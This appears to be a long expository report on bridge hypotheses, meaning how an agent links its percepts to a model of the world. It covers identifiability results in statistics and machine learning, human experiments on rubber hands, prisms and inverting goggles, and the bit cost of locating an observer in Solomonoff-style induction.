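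The claim regains its content if the arrow has to stand for a particular relation, such as "is followed a moment later by", which doesn't hold between a shoe and a teapot. An agent's hypotheses already have this much content, because its percepts arrive in an order and T is about what comes next. But Newman's objection still applies to the bridge. If any list of pairs can be a bridge, anything that goes through enough distinct states can count as the world. Philosophers have used the same method to map the states of a rock onto any computation. Bridges therefore need some restriction, usually a preference for short descriptions.

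### What simplicity can decide

Both the cycle and the clock need an instruction to start again after three steps, which the cycle puts in its law and the clock puts in its bridge. Suppose counting takes 4 bits, starting again takes 4 and the list of three colours takes 6. The cycle then has an 8-bit law and a 6-bit bridge, while the clock has a 4-bit law and a 10-bit bridge. Both total 14 bits, because moving an instruction from the law to the bridge doesn't change its length. The designers could break the tie by weighting bridge bits more heavily, but that would be their decision and not something the agent had learned.

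Another programming language could also break the tie, in either direction. If a language has a short instruction for laws that repeat, the cycle might take 11 bits, and the agent would favour it by 8 to 1. If another has a short instruction for reading colours off a running count, the clock might take 9 bits, and the agent would favour it by 32 to 1. Seeing a million colours would not change these odds. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, because it limits the difference between languages only to the length of a translator, which can easily be hundreds of bits, and a difference of three or five bits is enough to produce these odds.

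According to Sterkenburg, the choice of language matters less as a series gets longer, in the sense that the description length per symbol becomes nearly the same in any two languages. This doesn't help an agent choose between the cycle and the clock, because 9 bits and 14 bits are both close to zero when divided by a million colours. Sterkenburg also notes that choosing the language is equivalent to choosing the weights of the hypotheses. So an agent that prefers the cycle because it is simpler is relying on a preference that somebody gave it, which may well be sensible but isn't supported by the colours.

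### Worlds with a known number of states

With some assumptions about the world, percepts can fix everything except the names of the hidden states. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) proves this for hidden Markov models in which the number of states is known and no state's probabilities for the next state, or for the percepts, are a weighted sum of those of other states. If the hidden process is also stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, the probabilities of every run of three consecutive percepts determine both T and b, up to the labels of the states. Three percepts are enough because they are independent of each other given the middle state, so each provides separate evidence about that state.

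The plain cycle meets these conditions if the agent may start watching at any point in it. Its three states can be labelled in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) shows that for almost every model with d states, exactly d! versions make the same predictions, one for each labelling. Three of the cycle's six versions have the same law, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, and only the colours move round. In one of them, for instance, 1 gives M, 2 gives Y and 3 gives C. If the agent were told the full law, it would still have three possible bridges, unless it were also told where the cycle started.

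The most important assumption is that the agent knows the number of states. A cycle of six states, with two for each colour, also predicts C M Y C M Y. An agent told that there are three states can rule this cycle out, but an agent still working out what kind of world it is in would not know the number.

Even checking whether a model has rivals can be hard. Zubia and Jansen note that most known conditions can show that a model is identifiable but not that it isn't. They prove that an algorithm can always decide the question, using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the model. But they also prove that the problem is coNP-hard for some simple families of models, so a fast method probably doesn't exist.

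### Hidden quantities that mix

When the hidden states are continuous quantities, many more bridges can fit. Independent component analysis is a statistical method for recovering separate sources from mixtures, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. In the nonlinear version, the percepts are x = g(z), where z is a list of independent hidden quantities and the bridge g is an unknown function that mixes them without losing information. As *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) recounts, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem has infinitely many solutions without further assumptions.

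For example, suppose two lamps flicker independently, with each brightness following the same bell curve around an average. Plotting one brightness against the other gives a round cloud of points that is densest in the middle. Now suppose we turn the cloud about its centre, rotating the outer points further than the inner ones. The distribution of points stays the same, so the new coordinates also follow two independent bell curves, but each now mixes both lamps. A bridge that undoes the twist and then applies g gives the same percepts as before. The physics is still "two independent bell curves", and only the bridge has changed. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that components found in this way can be perfectly independent and still be mixtures of the true sources.

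Changing conditions can rule out the twist. Suppose the first lamp flickers more by day and the second more by night. The cloud is stretched in one direction by day and in the other by night, and a twist that leaves a round cloud unchanged will bend a stretched one. If some known variable, such as the time of day, changes the sources in enough different ways, the agent can recover each source except for its name and its scale of measurement. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) reaches the same result without such a variable by restricting the bridge, with conditions on which sources affect which percepts.

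Regularity over time also helps. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a program trained to turn each image into a short list of numbers, so that successive images get similar numbers while the numbers as a whole stay spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud. Suppose each lamp's brightness has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a moment earlier. A weighted sum of the two brightnesses keeps that correlation, but the part of a coordinate that depends on their squares has a correlation of only 0.9², or 0.81. Nonlinear coordinates are therefore worse at keeping successive images similar, and Klindt and colleagues prove that the best coordinates are the true quantities, up to a rotation or reflection.

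The program might still describe the room by the sum and difference of the two brightnesses instead of by the lamps. They prove that this doesn't affect planning if the costs are the same after any rotation, which isn't true of a goal like "keep the first lamp bright". They also prove that, among worlds whose hidden quantities are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change with additive noise, only quantities with bell-shaped distributions give this guarantee.

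### Several senses

A second sense lets the agent check which parts of its model any rival model would also need. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observables but may explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent can be sure its hidden variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, if and only if its own variable meets two conditions. First, once the variable's value is known, neither observable carries further information about the other. Second, each observable alone is enough to work out that value. The result assumes that the other agent's variable also meets the first condition.

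Suppose the agent with the colours also hears a tone that goes low, middle, high in step with them. The position in the cycle meets both conditions, so an agent that believes in the clock must have a variable that determines this position. It does, because the remainder when the count is divided by three gives the position. An agent that believes only in the cycle needs no variable that determines the count, because no colour or tone reveals how far the clock has counted. The second sense doesn't rule out the clock, but it does show that both agents' models include the cycle.

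It also affects the bit counts. If the tones take 6 bits to list, as the colours do, the cycle now takes 20 bits. The clock takes 24, because its bridge needs two instructions to start again after three steps, one for the colours and one for the tones. The 4-bit difference favours the cycle by 16 to 1. A language that let the two halves of the bridge share one instruction would restore the tie, but the agent would then have put its physics in the bridge, which would contain its own three-state cycle.

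The conditions usually hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. One can nearly always tell from either batch which side the coin favours, but not its exact bias. Another agent's variable must therefore nearly determine the favoured side, though it need not contain the exact bias.

### Acting and looking inside

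A simple experiment can sometimes distinguish hypotheses that no amount of watching could. A steady high reading fits both a normal camera with a lit lamp and a reversed camera in a dark room. If the robot covers the lens, a normal camera will give a low reading and a reversed one will still give a high reading. The only remaining alternative just renames things, swapping "bright" and "dark" everywhere so that lamps give off "darkness" and lens caps give off "light".

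However, the robot has to vary its actions. Suppose a lamp's brightness each day is half the previous day's plus 0.3 times the setting of a dial, and the robot always sets the dial to the current brightness. Each day, it will see the lamp fade to 0.8 of the previous day's brightness. A lamp that fades at that rate by itself, with a dial that does nothing, would look the same. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* that when actions are a fixed function of the state, the data determine only the combined effect of the state and the action. They prove that a learner can recover both the hidden state and the effects of actions, up to a rotation or reflection, if the actions vary enough in each state and the true quantities are easier to predict than any distorted version of them.

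A little variation in the robot's actions is enough in theory but may not be in practice. If the robot adds random variation of size σ to its usual actions, a model with a small error on those actions can have an error 1/σ² times as large on others, or a hundred times as large when σ = 0.1. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, more varied actions improved both the predictions and the plans based on them. Their proofs assume linear laws and percepts that reveal the complete state, but a camera can't show what is inside a closed cupboard.

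The robot can also point a microscope at its own memory. The images reach it as percepts, so they can't rule out a renaming. But if it sees the same pattern of charge whenever its percept is 200, every joint hypothesis has to account for the match. A hypothesis that includes the memory chip can explain the image and the percept together. The bare clock needs a longer bridge to produce the images as well, and the added complexity counts against it. Which hypothesis is favored again depends partly on the language.

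### The same bridge everywhere

Another way to break ties is to require the same bridge everywhere. If the robot's readings change when it rolls from the kitchen into the hall, it must attribute the change to the hall. This rule would exclude Cai's Hypothesis B, in which grey tiles look different to the north.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a learner can recover with such a rule. The laws connecting the hidden variables may change between environments, but the function from hidden variables to percepts stays the same. The paper proves that if the environments differ in enough ways, a learner can recover which variables cause which, and each variable up to a blend with some of its direct causes. For three variables in a chain, one of the conditions alone requires nine environments.

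If something intervenes on the hidden variables, fewer environments may be enough. An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as when someone sets a lamp's brightness by hand. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) allow each intervention to affect several variables at once, and the learner need not know which ones. For any two variables, there must be one environment that intervenes on the first but not the second, and another that intervenes on the second but not the first. Four environments can meet this condition for six variables, if each variable is affected in a different pair of environments, and ten can meet it for 252. Given these interventions, one undisturbed environment and some variation in the noise, the learner can recover the causes, the variables and the bridge, except for the variables' names and scales.

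In their model, the percepts are an exact linear function of the hidden variables, and that function is the same in every environment. A camera that fogs up whenever the robot enters a cold hall breaks this assumption. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, likewise states that results of this kind hold only if the model restricts which aspects of the laws and of the measurement may change.

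## How human brains revise the link between senses and world

As children grow, their arms get longer and their eyes move further apart. Signals that once meant a hand was 30 centimetres away come to mean it is 50 centimetres away, so a brain can't keep the same bridge hypothesis for life. If we count all the nerve signals from the eyes, skin and joints as the brain's percepts, even those the person doesn't consciously feel, the brain has much the same problem as the robot with the new camera. When sight and touch disagree, the cause may lie in the world or in the link to the senses.

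Psychologists change the link between the senses and the world to study how people cope. They use fake hands, prisms, goggles that turn the view upside down, and devices that turn pictures into vibrations or sounds.

### The rubber hand illusion

In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen sat ten people at a table, each with the left arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber hand in view. For ten minutes the experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with small paintbrushes, synchronizing the strokes as closely as they could. Afterwards people reported that they had seemed to feel the brush they could see, not the one touching their skin. Eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own without prompting.

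A second experiment tested whether the felt position of the hand had moved. With their eyes closed, people slid their right index finger along an edge under the table until it seemed level with their left one. After synchronous stroking, they stopped on average 23 millimetres nearer the rubber hand than before. A control group, stroked slightly out of time, stopped 13 millimetres further from it than before. This group reported the illusion only 7 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the other group. Psychologists call the shift in felt position proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

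Someone in this position sees a brush on a hand in one place and feels a brush on a hand in another. The mismatch could come from the world, if there are two hands, or from the bridge, if there is one hand and the sense of its position is off. These explanations parallel Cai's Hypotheses A and B. Strokes that match in time favour the one-hand explanation, because two separate brushes would rarely be so well synchronised by chance.

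Reports of ownership don't always match the drift. *The Rubber Hand Illusion* describes an experiment in which robot arms did the stroking and paused regularly so that people could say whether a projected dot was to the left or right of their hidden finger. According to the paper's subtitle, ownership and drift "do not go hand in hand", so a shift in where people feel their hand is isn't enough to show that they feel the rubber hand is theirs.

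*Visual capture of touch* (2000) measured response speed instead. People had to say whether a vibration was at their index finger or thumb while ignoring lights that could be level with either. A light at the wrong level slowed them down. The lights interfered more when rubber hands seemed to be holding them, provided the rubber hands lined up with the person's own hidden hands. This result is harder to explain as people saying what the experimenter wants to hear.

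In 2007 two teams extended the illusion to the whole body. Henrik Ehrsson gave people a headset showing live video from two cameras behind them, so they saw their own back. He touched each person's chest, out of view, while moving a second rod just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. People reported that they seemed to be sitting behind their own body. They also sweated more when he swung a hammer at the empty space below the cameras if the two rods had moved in time with each other. Bigna Lenggenhager, Olaf Blanke and colleagues stroked people's backs while they watched their own back two metres in front of them. The researchers then blindfolded them, led them backwards and asked them to return to where they had been standing. If the strokes they saw had matched the strokes they felt, people tended to go too far forward, towards the body they had seen.

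### One cause or two

Samad, Chung and Shams proposed a mathematical account of these illusions in *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*. They suggest that the nervous system infers whether sight, touch and felt position have a common cause. If the seen and felt positions disagree, as they do when the rubber hand lies beside the real one, the nervous system may need extra evidence, such as seen and felt touches that match in time, to conclude that a common cause is probable.

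Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, fitted a model of this kind to each participant's answers. In their experiment, robots tap the rubber hand and the real one, sometimes with a delay in between. The nervous system gets a noisy measurement of the delay, x. If there is one cause, the true delay is zero, and x differs from zero only because of sensory noise with a standard deviation of σ. If there are two, the model assumes that true delays follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 348 milliseconds, the same spread as the delays in the experiment. By Bayes' rule,

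P(one | x) / P(two | x) = p/(1 − p) × N(x; σ²) / N(x; σ² + 348²)

where p is the prior probability of one cause and N(x; v) is the height at x of a bell curve centred on zero with variance v. The person answers that the rubber hand feels like their own if the ratio is above one, apart from occasional slips.

When people had a clear view, the fitted values averaged p = 0.80 and σ = 116 milliseconds, so the prior odds are four to one in favour of a single cause. If the measured delay is zero, the narrow curve is 3.2 times as high as the wide one, and the odds rise to about 13 to one. At a measured delay of 300 milliseconds, the narrow curve is 0.16 times as high as the wide one, and the probability of a single cause falls to 38 percent. The two explanations are equally probable at about 275 milliseconds.

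The model also predicts that a poor view strengthens the illusion. With the most visual noise in the experiment, σ rose to 178 milliseconds. A measured delay of 300 milliseconds could then easily be an error, so the probability of a single cause rises from 38 to 74 percent, and the tipping point moves to about 417 milliseconds.

Chancel and colleagues recruited 18 people and kept the 15 who had a clear rubber hand illusion in a preliminary test. In each trial, the robots tapped both hands for 12 seconds, either together or 150, 300 or 500 milliseconds apart. Augmented-reality glasses hid part of the view by turning each pixel white with a probability of 0, 30 or 50 percent. Participants then said whether the rubber hand had felt like their own, and each made 252 judgments. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the shortest and longest delays.

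| Visual noise | Taps together | Rubber hand first by 500 ms | Real hand first by 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 13 | 10 |
| 30% | 96 | 21 | 18 |
| 50% | 95 | 26 | 29 |

As predicted, noise made people more tolerant of delays. But a simpler rule, that people say yes whenever the measured delay is below a fixed limit, however noisy the view is, did nearly as well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the causal-inference model scored 0.62 and the fixed limit 0.60. Other statistics favoured causal inference more clearly. One gave an 87 percent chance that causal inference describes more people like these participants than the fixed limit does. When the same participants judged only whether the taps were simultaneous, that chance was 54 percent, which hardly favours either model. People could also have learned a separate limit for each noise level, though Chancel and colleagues think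 this unlikely because the levels were mixed together and nobody got feedback.

It isn't entirely clear what p represents. Its value of 0.80 doesn't match the frequency of simultaneous taps in the experiment, which was only one trial in seven. Chancel and colleagues think it may come from everyday life, where a hand in that position is nearly always one's own. They acknowledge that it could equally be a bias in how people answer, and could be affected by cues about what the experimenters hoped to find.

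In *Causal Inference of Body Ownership in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Chancel, Iriye and Ehrsson (2022) looked for the inference in the brain. They scanned 30 people during a similar task and fitted the model to activity in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain that combines signals from several senses.

### Suggestion and expectation

All this assumes that people's answers describe what they perceive. NeuroBanter's *What’s up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020) points out that claims about the feeling of ownership usually depend on people agreeing with statements like "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". Participants might work out what the experimenter expects and then have, or report, the expected experience.

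In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) use "phenomenological control" to mean the ability to respond to a suggestion by really feeling a touch or seeing something that isn't there. Some people can do this, and the experience seems involuntary to them, so Lush and colleagues don't accuse anyone of lying. They measured this ability in 353 people with a hypnotisability scale that runs from 0 to 5, and then stroked their hands to test for the rubber hand illusion.

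The more hypnotisable people were, the more strongly they agreed that the rubber hand felt like theirs. After synchronous stroking, each additional point on the hypnotisability scale was associated with a 0.57-point increase on a seven-point measure of agreement. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in these ratings and about 2 percent of the variation in drift, the shift in where people felt their real hand was. In the most direct test of whether expectation causes the illusion, the researchers told some participants to expect it from out-of-time strokes. This didn't measurably change people's expectations, so the experiment couldn't establish that expectation causes the illusion.

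Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the same data. They argued for measuring the illusion by the difference between synchronous and asynchronous stroking, not by the synchronous ratings alone. In the full sample, hypnotisability had no significant relationship with this difference. For the ratings, the data were 5.7 times as probable with no relationship as with one, but for drift they were only 1.7 times as probable. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of participants had the illusion.

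Both groups' results make sense if suggestion raises people's ratings however the hand is stroked. Each extra point of hypnotisability also went with a rating 0.70 higher after asynchronous stroking, so most of its effect cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. If suggestion produced the difference between the ratings, more hypnotisable people should have shown a larger difference, but they didn't.

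Expectations remain a problem for defenders of the illusion. The 124 participants who received no instructions expected, on average, to agree slightly with the illusion statements after synchronous stroking (0.7 on a scale from −3 to +3) and to disagree slightly after asynchronous stroking (−0.6). Their actual ratings averaged 0.9 and −0.7. People can apparently guess the result quite well, although an individual's expectation accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in ratings after synchronous stroking. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* extends the objection to measures that don't ask about the feeling directly.

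Lush and Seth (2022) replied to Ehrsson's group that top-down control probably drives the reports at least in part. Mel Slater and Ehrsson argued the opposite the same year in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, pointing out that the average participant scored only 1.6 out of 5 for hypnotisability and so was unlikely to be able to hallucinate vividly. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much each factor contributes. *Individual Differences in the Rubber Hand Illusion Are Related to Sensory Suggestibility* (Marotta, Tinazzi and colleagues, 2016) had already linked the illusion's strength to suggestibility in 70 volunteers, while also treating the illusion as a product of combined senses.

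Settling the question requires changing what people expect without changing the strokes, as Lush and colleagues tried to do. Until it is settled, the effect of visual noise is probably the best evidence for an inference about causes. Many participants could guess that out-of-time taps should weaken the illusion, but it is less obvious that a noisy picture should make them say yes more often.

### Pointing through prisms

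A lasting change in the link between sight and movement is easier to demonstrate, because it shows up as pointing errors. A wedge-shaped prism bends light so that everything looks shifted to one side. If it shifts the view by 10 degrees, someone who points quickly at a target 60 centimetres away will at first miss by about 10 centimetres. After a few dozen attempts they are accurate again, as long as they can see where their finger ends up. When they take the prisms off, they miss in the other direction, until this after-effect wears off within minutes of practice. The after-effect shows that the link itself changed, because someone who had only been aiming to one side on purpose could have stopped at once.

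In the 1960s Charles Harris investigated what changes when people adapt to a prism. After people had practised with one hand while looking through the prism, he had them close their eyes and point at sounds. They missed with the practised hand, but the other hand was nearly as accurate as before. A change in vision alone would not have affected pointing at sounds. Harris concluded that people had corrected for the prism's distortion of their vision by changing their sense of where the practised arm was, even though that sense had been accurate.

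Either correction would make the seen and felt positions of the hand agree again, so people couldn't tell from practice with that hand which sense was wrong. They could have learned this from the other hand and the sounds, much as the window and the charger helped the robot with its new camera, but Harris ran these tests after the correction had already happened. Other experiments have found changes in vision too, especially when people see their hand only at the end of each movement.

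Acting helps people learn the new link. In 1958 Richard Held and Alan Hein had people watch one of their hands through prisms. Some people moved the hand themselves, while an apparatus moved it for the others. Only those who moved the hand themselves adapted, although both groups saw their hands move. Later experiments have produced some adaptation without active movement, so acting doesn't seem to be necessary.

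What people learn can be limited to the movement they practise. In the 1990s Thomas Thach's group had people throw balls overhand at a target while wearing prisms. Once they had adapted, most of them still threw underhand as though they had never worn the prisms. But people who practised for weeks, both with and without the prisms, could eventually hit the target on the first throw either way, because they had kept two calibrations and could switch between them.

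### Turning the world upside down

The lens of the eye casts an upside-down image on the retina. According to Scientific American's *Right-Side Up*, the brain doesn't need to turn this image over for people to see the world upright, because it has only a pattern of nerve impulses, not a copy of the picture. In this report's terms, "up" in the pattern is a name that a bridge hypothesis has to connect with "up" in the world, and either orientation would work. If so, people might be able to learn the opposite connection.

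In the 1890s, George Stratton, a psychologist at Berkeley, wore a tube of lenses over one eye. It turned the image right way up on his retina, so the world looked upside down. He wore it for 87 hours over about a week and reported moments of upright vision towards the end. From the 1930s, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran longer experiments in Innsbruck with mirrors and prisms. Kohler once wore reversing goggles day and night for 124 days.

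*The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Innsbruck experiments usually went. For the first three days, people held cups upside down to have them filled and stepped over ceiling lamps that seemed to be at their feet. By the fifth day, an object might suddenly look upright when they traced its outline with their hands. From the sixth day, Sachse and colleagues write, people saw everything upright and moved without mistakes. When they took the goggles off, the world looked upside down again for a few minutes.

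In 1999 David Linden and colleagues tested the claim about upright vision without relying only on people's descriptions. Four men, including three of the researchers, wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and in the second half of the experiment they rode bicycles and found their way around a crowded department store. Fine movements took longer to recover, and on the last day copying an object in building bricks still took twice as long as before. None of them reported upright vision at any point.

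One test used shading. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc bright at the top looks like a bump and one bright at the bottom looks like a hollow. Turning the picture over swaps the two. If the men's vision had turned upright, the bumps should have looked like bumps again, but three of them saw hollows until the end. The fourth man's answers became ambiguous from the fifth day. All four also continued to read faster when the text was upside down, because the goggles then flipped it back to its usual orientation on the retina.

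Brain scans were consistent with these results. The visual cortex contains a map in which neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the view. Between 64.5 and 86 percent of the measured points on this map kept the same position while the men wore the goggles, and the researchers attributed the shifts in the rest to variation between scans. If the map had flipped, the figure would have been close to zero.

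The experiment was small and can't rule out changes that take months, but its results conflict with the claim that vision becomes permanently upright on the sixth day. Linden's group also pointed out that earlier investigators hadn't tested their subjects' reports with tasks of this kind. Some works still repeat stronger claims. *Movement as a Somaesthetic Source of Subjectivity*, for example, cites the philosopher Alva Noë for the claim that, with left-right reversing goggles, both sides eventually return to their proper places. The evidence that people relearn how to move is much stronger than the evidence that what they see flips back.

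Experiments on animals suggest that the early stages of vision have little room to adjust. When researchers rotated the eyes of kittens and adult cats, the animals failed to adapt and, within days, almost stopped using their vision. Cells in their visual cortex became much less responsive, and only the adult cats recovered when their normal view was restored. In monkeys that wore left-right reversing prisms for six weeks, 43 of 119 cells in the primary visual cortex responded to both sides of the view instead of just the usual one. These cells had no preference for the direction or orientation of what they responded to, and Linden's group thought they had deteriorated rather than relearned.

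### Pictures on the skin and in the ears

Goggles rearrange the signals from one sense, while sensory substitution sends pictures through a different sense. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a chair with a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrators in its back. A television camera controlled the vibrators, so that a bright shape in front of the camera became a vibrating shape on the skin. Blind people using the chair first learned to tell lines and simple shapes apart, and then to recognise everyday objects such as a cup or a telephone. They took minutes to identify the first objects but got much faster with practice.

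Participants began to report objects in front of them only when they controlled the camera themselves. When somebody else moved it, they felt patterns of vibration on their backs. In one well-known incident, an experimenter used the zoom lens without warning, and the person in the chair drew back as if something were coming towards him. The vibrations were behind him, so he was responding to an object he perceived in front of him rather than to the place on his skin where the percepts arrived.

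Sound can also convey images. The vOICe, which Peter Meijer published in 1992, scans an image from left to right about once a second. The height of a point sets the pitch and its brightness sets the loudness, so a bright line that rises from left to right becomes a rising tone. The designers of such a device fix the mapping from camera to sound, and users have to learn the rest of the bridge, from the sound to the objects in the room.

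A direction-sensing belt gives people information they never had. Peter König's group in Osnabrück built one with a ring of vibrators, in which the one nearest north is always on. In a study reported in 2005, four people wore it for six weeks. All four could learn to use the signal, but only two said their experience of space had changed. This is weak evidence for a new sense, because there were so few people and expectation might easily have influenced their reports. It is better evidence that people can learn what an unfamiliar signal means, as the robot would have to do with a colour camera.

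Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray argued in 2012 that sensory substitution resembles reading more than seeing. A reader grasps the meaning of a sentence almost without noticing the letters, but still sees them, and reading depends on language and vision that the person already had. Users of substitution devices can likewise still attend to the buzzing or the tones, and they usually learn through long, deliberate practice. On this view, they have learned to interpret touch or sound, and the original link from skin to touch remains intact.

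The man who drew back from the zoom lens is evidence against the reading account, but he doesn't refute it, because fluent readers also react to a frightening word before they have time to think. Brain scans don't settle the matter either, because the visual cortex of blind people responds both when they use such devices and when they read Braille. In any case, the reading account fits well with a theory of bridges, since a bridge can have several stages and people may add a new stage at the end without changing the earlier ones.

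### Calibration without explicit hypotheses

In these experiments, people act as if the mapping from signals to the world is uncertain, and they revise it together with their picture of the world. A tap on the skin can be evidence about where the hand is and about whether the hand they see is the one they feel. But only some revisions seem possible. The rubber hand generally has to look like a hand and lie where a real arm could reach, and delays of more than about 300 milliseconds usually destroy the illusion. There is some flexibility within these limits. *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* mentions an experiment in which people still felt that virtual hands were theirs after the left and right ones had been swapped.

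The brain has more trouble adjusting to the loss of a limb. Many people who lose an arm continue to feel it, sometimes for decades, although they can see that it is gone. Vilayanur Ramachandran had amputees look in a mirror that made their remaining arm appear where the missing one would be. When somebody touched the real arm, several felt the touch in the missing one. A robot with an equally limited range of bridge hypotheses would keep attributing signals to a camera after somebody had removed it.

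None of this shows that the brain stores bridge hypotheses in the form that Bensinger proposed, as explicit claims with probabilities attached. A much simpler mechanism could produce prism adaptation. Suppose a machine adds a correction to its aim and, after every throw, adjusts the correction by a fifth of the error. With a prism that shifts the view by 10 degrees, it misses by 10 degrees, then 8, then 6.4, and after ten throws it is about 1 degree off. When the prism is removed, the machine misses by about 9 degrees on the other side and then gradually recovers. It adapts and has an after-effect, but it stores only its current correction, with no alternative hypotheses.

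The causal-inference model fits people's answers better than a fixed limit does, but it too describes only which answers should follow from which signals, and many different mechanisms could produce those answers. Botvinick and Cohen explained their own results with an artificial neural network in which sight, touch and felt position adjust to one another until they agree, and no part of such a network has to represent the sentence "that hand is mine".

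The calibration also appears to ignore what the person knows. In 2006 Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer had people steer a cursor towards a target, then rotated its path by 45 degrees. They explained the rotation and told people to aim at a neighbouring target 45 degrees the other way, which worked immediately. But as people continued, their movements drifted further and further off target, because an automatic correction was gradually adding to the deliberate one. An agent with a single explicit bridge hypothesis would have corrected for the rotation only once.

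People also hold explicit bridge hypotheses, which they can state and reason from. Someone in the rubber hand experiment may feel that the hand is theirs even though they know it is rubber. Linden's subjects sometimes felt that they, rather than the world, were upside down. They knew that this was wrong and that the goggles were the cause, but knowing it didn't make the picture look upright.

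## The cost in bits of locating the observer

An agent whose hypothesis describes a whole universe also has to locate itself in that universe. In Solomonoff induction this takes bits, like any other part of a hypothesis. The locating cost is the number of bits needed, beyond those that specify the world's laws and state, to specify which part of the world is the observer and how to read off its percepts. Some theories look extremely simple only because they leave these bits out.

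### A program that runs every universe

Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) describes the most extreme case. Suppose a computer could generate our universe moment by moment, writing each state as a string of bits. A program that generates only this universe must contain its laws, its starting state and the outcome of every event that the laws leave to chance. A program that runs all possible programs needs only a rule for taking turns. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the first eight steps go to programs 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 4. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs, so if our universe is computable, the output contains it. Schmidhuber's phrase for this is "all universes are cheaper than just one", meaning that the program that generates all of them takes fewer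 bits to write than the program that generates only ours.

By itself, though, this program predicts nothing. Its output includes histories in which the robot's lamp stays on, histories in which the lamp turns into a teapot, and histories with no lamps at all. To predict its next pixel, the robot has to know which history it is in and where it is in that history.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber considers which possible history of the universe you are in. By Bayes' rule, the probability that you are in a particular history, given that you exist, is proportional to that history's prior if it contains you and is zero if it doesn't. He proves that if the prior has a finite description, any history without a short description gets a very low probability.

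The speed prior, which he finds most plausible, also counts running time. It comes from a faster way of taking turns, which works in phases. In phase 3, for example, each one-bit program runs for four steps, each two-bit program for two and each three-bit program for one. Each further phase doubles these times. A universe's total in bits is then roughly the length of its program plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 100-bit program that needs 2^50 steps totals 150 bits, so it gets less weight than a 120-bit program that needs only 2^20 steps and totals 140.

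This prior implies that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program could compute. Schmidhuber conceded there was no evidence of such a pattern and suggested that nobody had looked for one systematically.

He treats "contains you" as a yes-or-no property of a universe. If a universe contains you, locating you in it adds no bits, even if you are the only observer in an immense cloud of gas.

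### Counting the observer's bits

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, adds the missing cost. He takes an observer's experience to be a single string of bits, like the file that a video camera records. One program, q, generates the universe. A second program, s, reads the universe and prints the observer's string. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has recorded so far, Hutter's rule selects the one with the smallest total,

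Length(q) + Length(s),

and the observer runs that pair further to predict what comes next. Here q is a physical hypothesis, and s is a bridge rule that includes an address. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adopts the same rule under the name "Hutter Observer Localization".

Hutter illustrates the trade-off with the history of astronomy. A small child takes itself to be the centre of the world, so its address is always (0, 0, 0). The geocentric model puts the Earth at the centre, so a person needs an address on it. The heliocentric model puts the Sun at the centre, so locating the observer also requires specifying which of eight planets it is on, which takes three bits, and converting positions around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. If both models fit the observations equally well, the heliocentric model is better only if it saves more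 bits in q than it adds to s. For example, if its simpler orbits save 500 bits and the conversion takes 100, the heliocentric model is 397 bits shorter after including the three bits for the planet.

The same comparison works for theories of everything. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. He expects string theory to need about as many bits, because the theory is more elegant but the program must also specify how its extra dimensions are folded up. In the table below, the 16,000 is his guess and the other numbers are invented. The observer is a robot that has recorded a billion bits.

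| Theory | Bits for the world | Bits for the observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universe with our laws | 16,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 |
| Many universes with different constants | 15,200 | 2,000 | 17,200 |
| Every computable universe | 500 | 17,000 | 17,500 |
| Every string of bits | 100 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,100 |

In the second row, the theory doesn't give the values of the physical constants, so the robot has to specify them to say which universe it is in. In the third row, the robot has to pick out our universe by giving the program that generates it, which takes 16,000 bits, as before. Running every universe therefore saves no bits, and the program that takes turns running them adds a few hundred.

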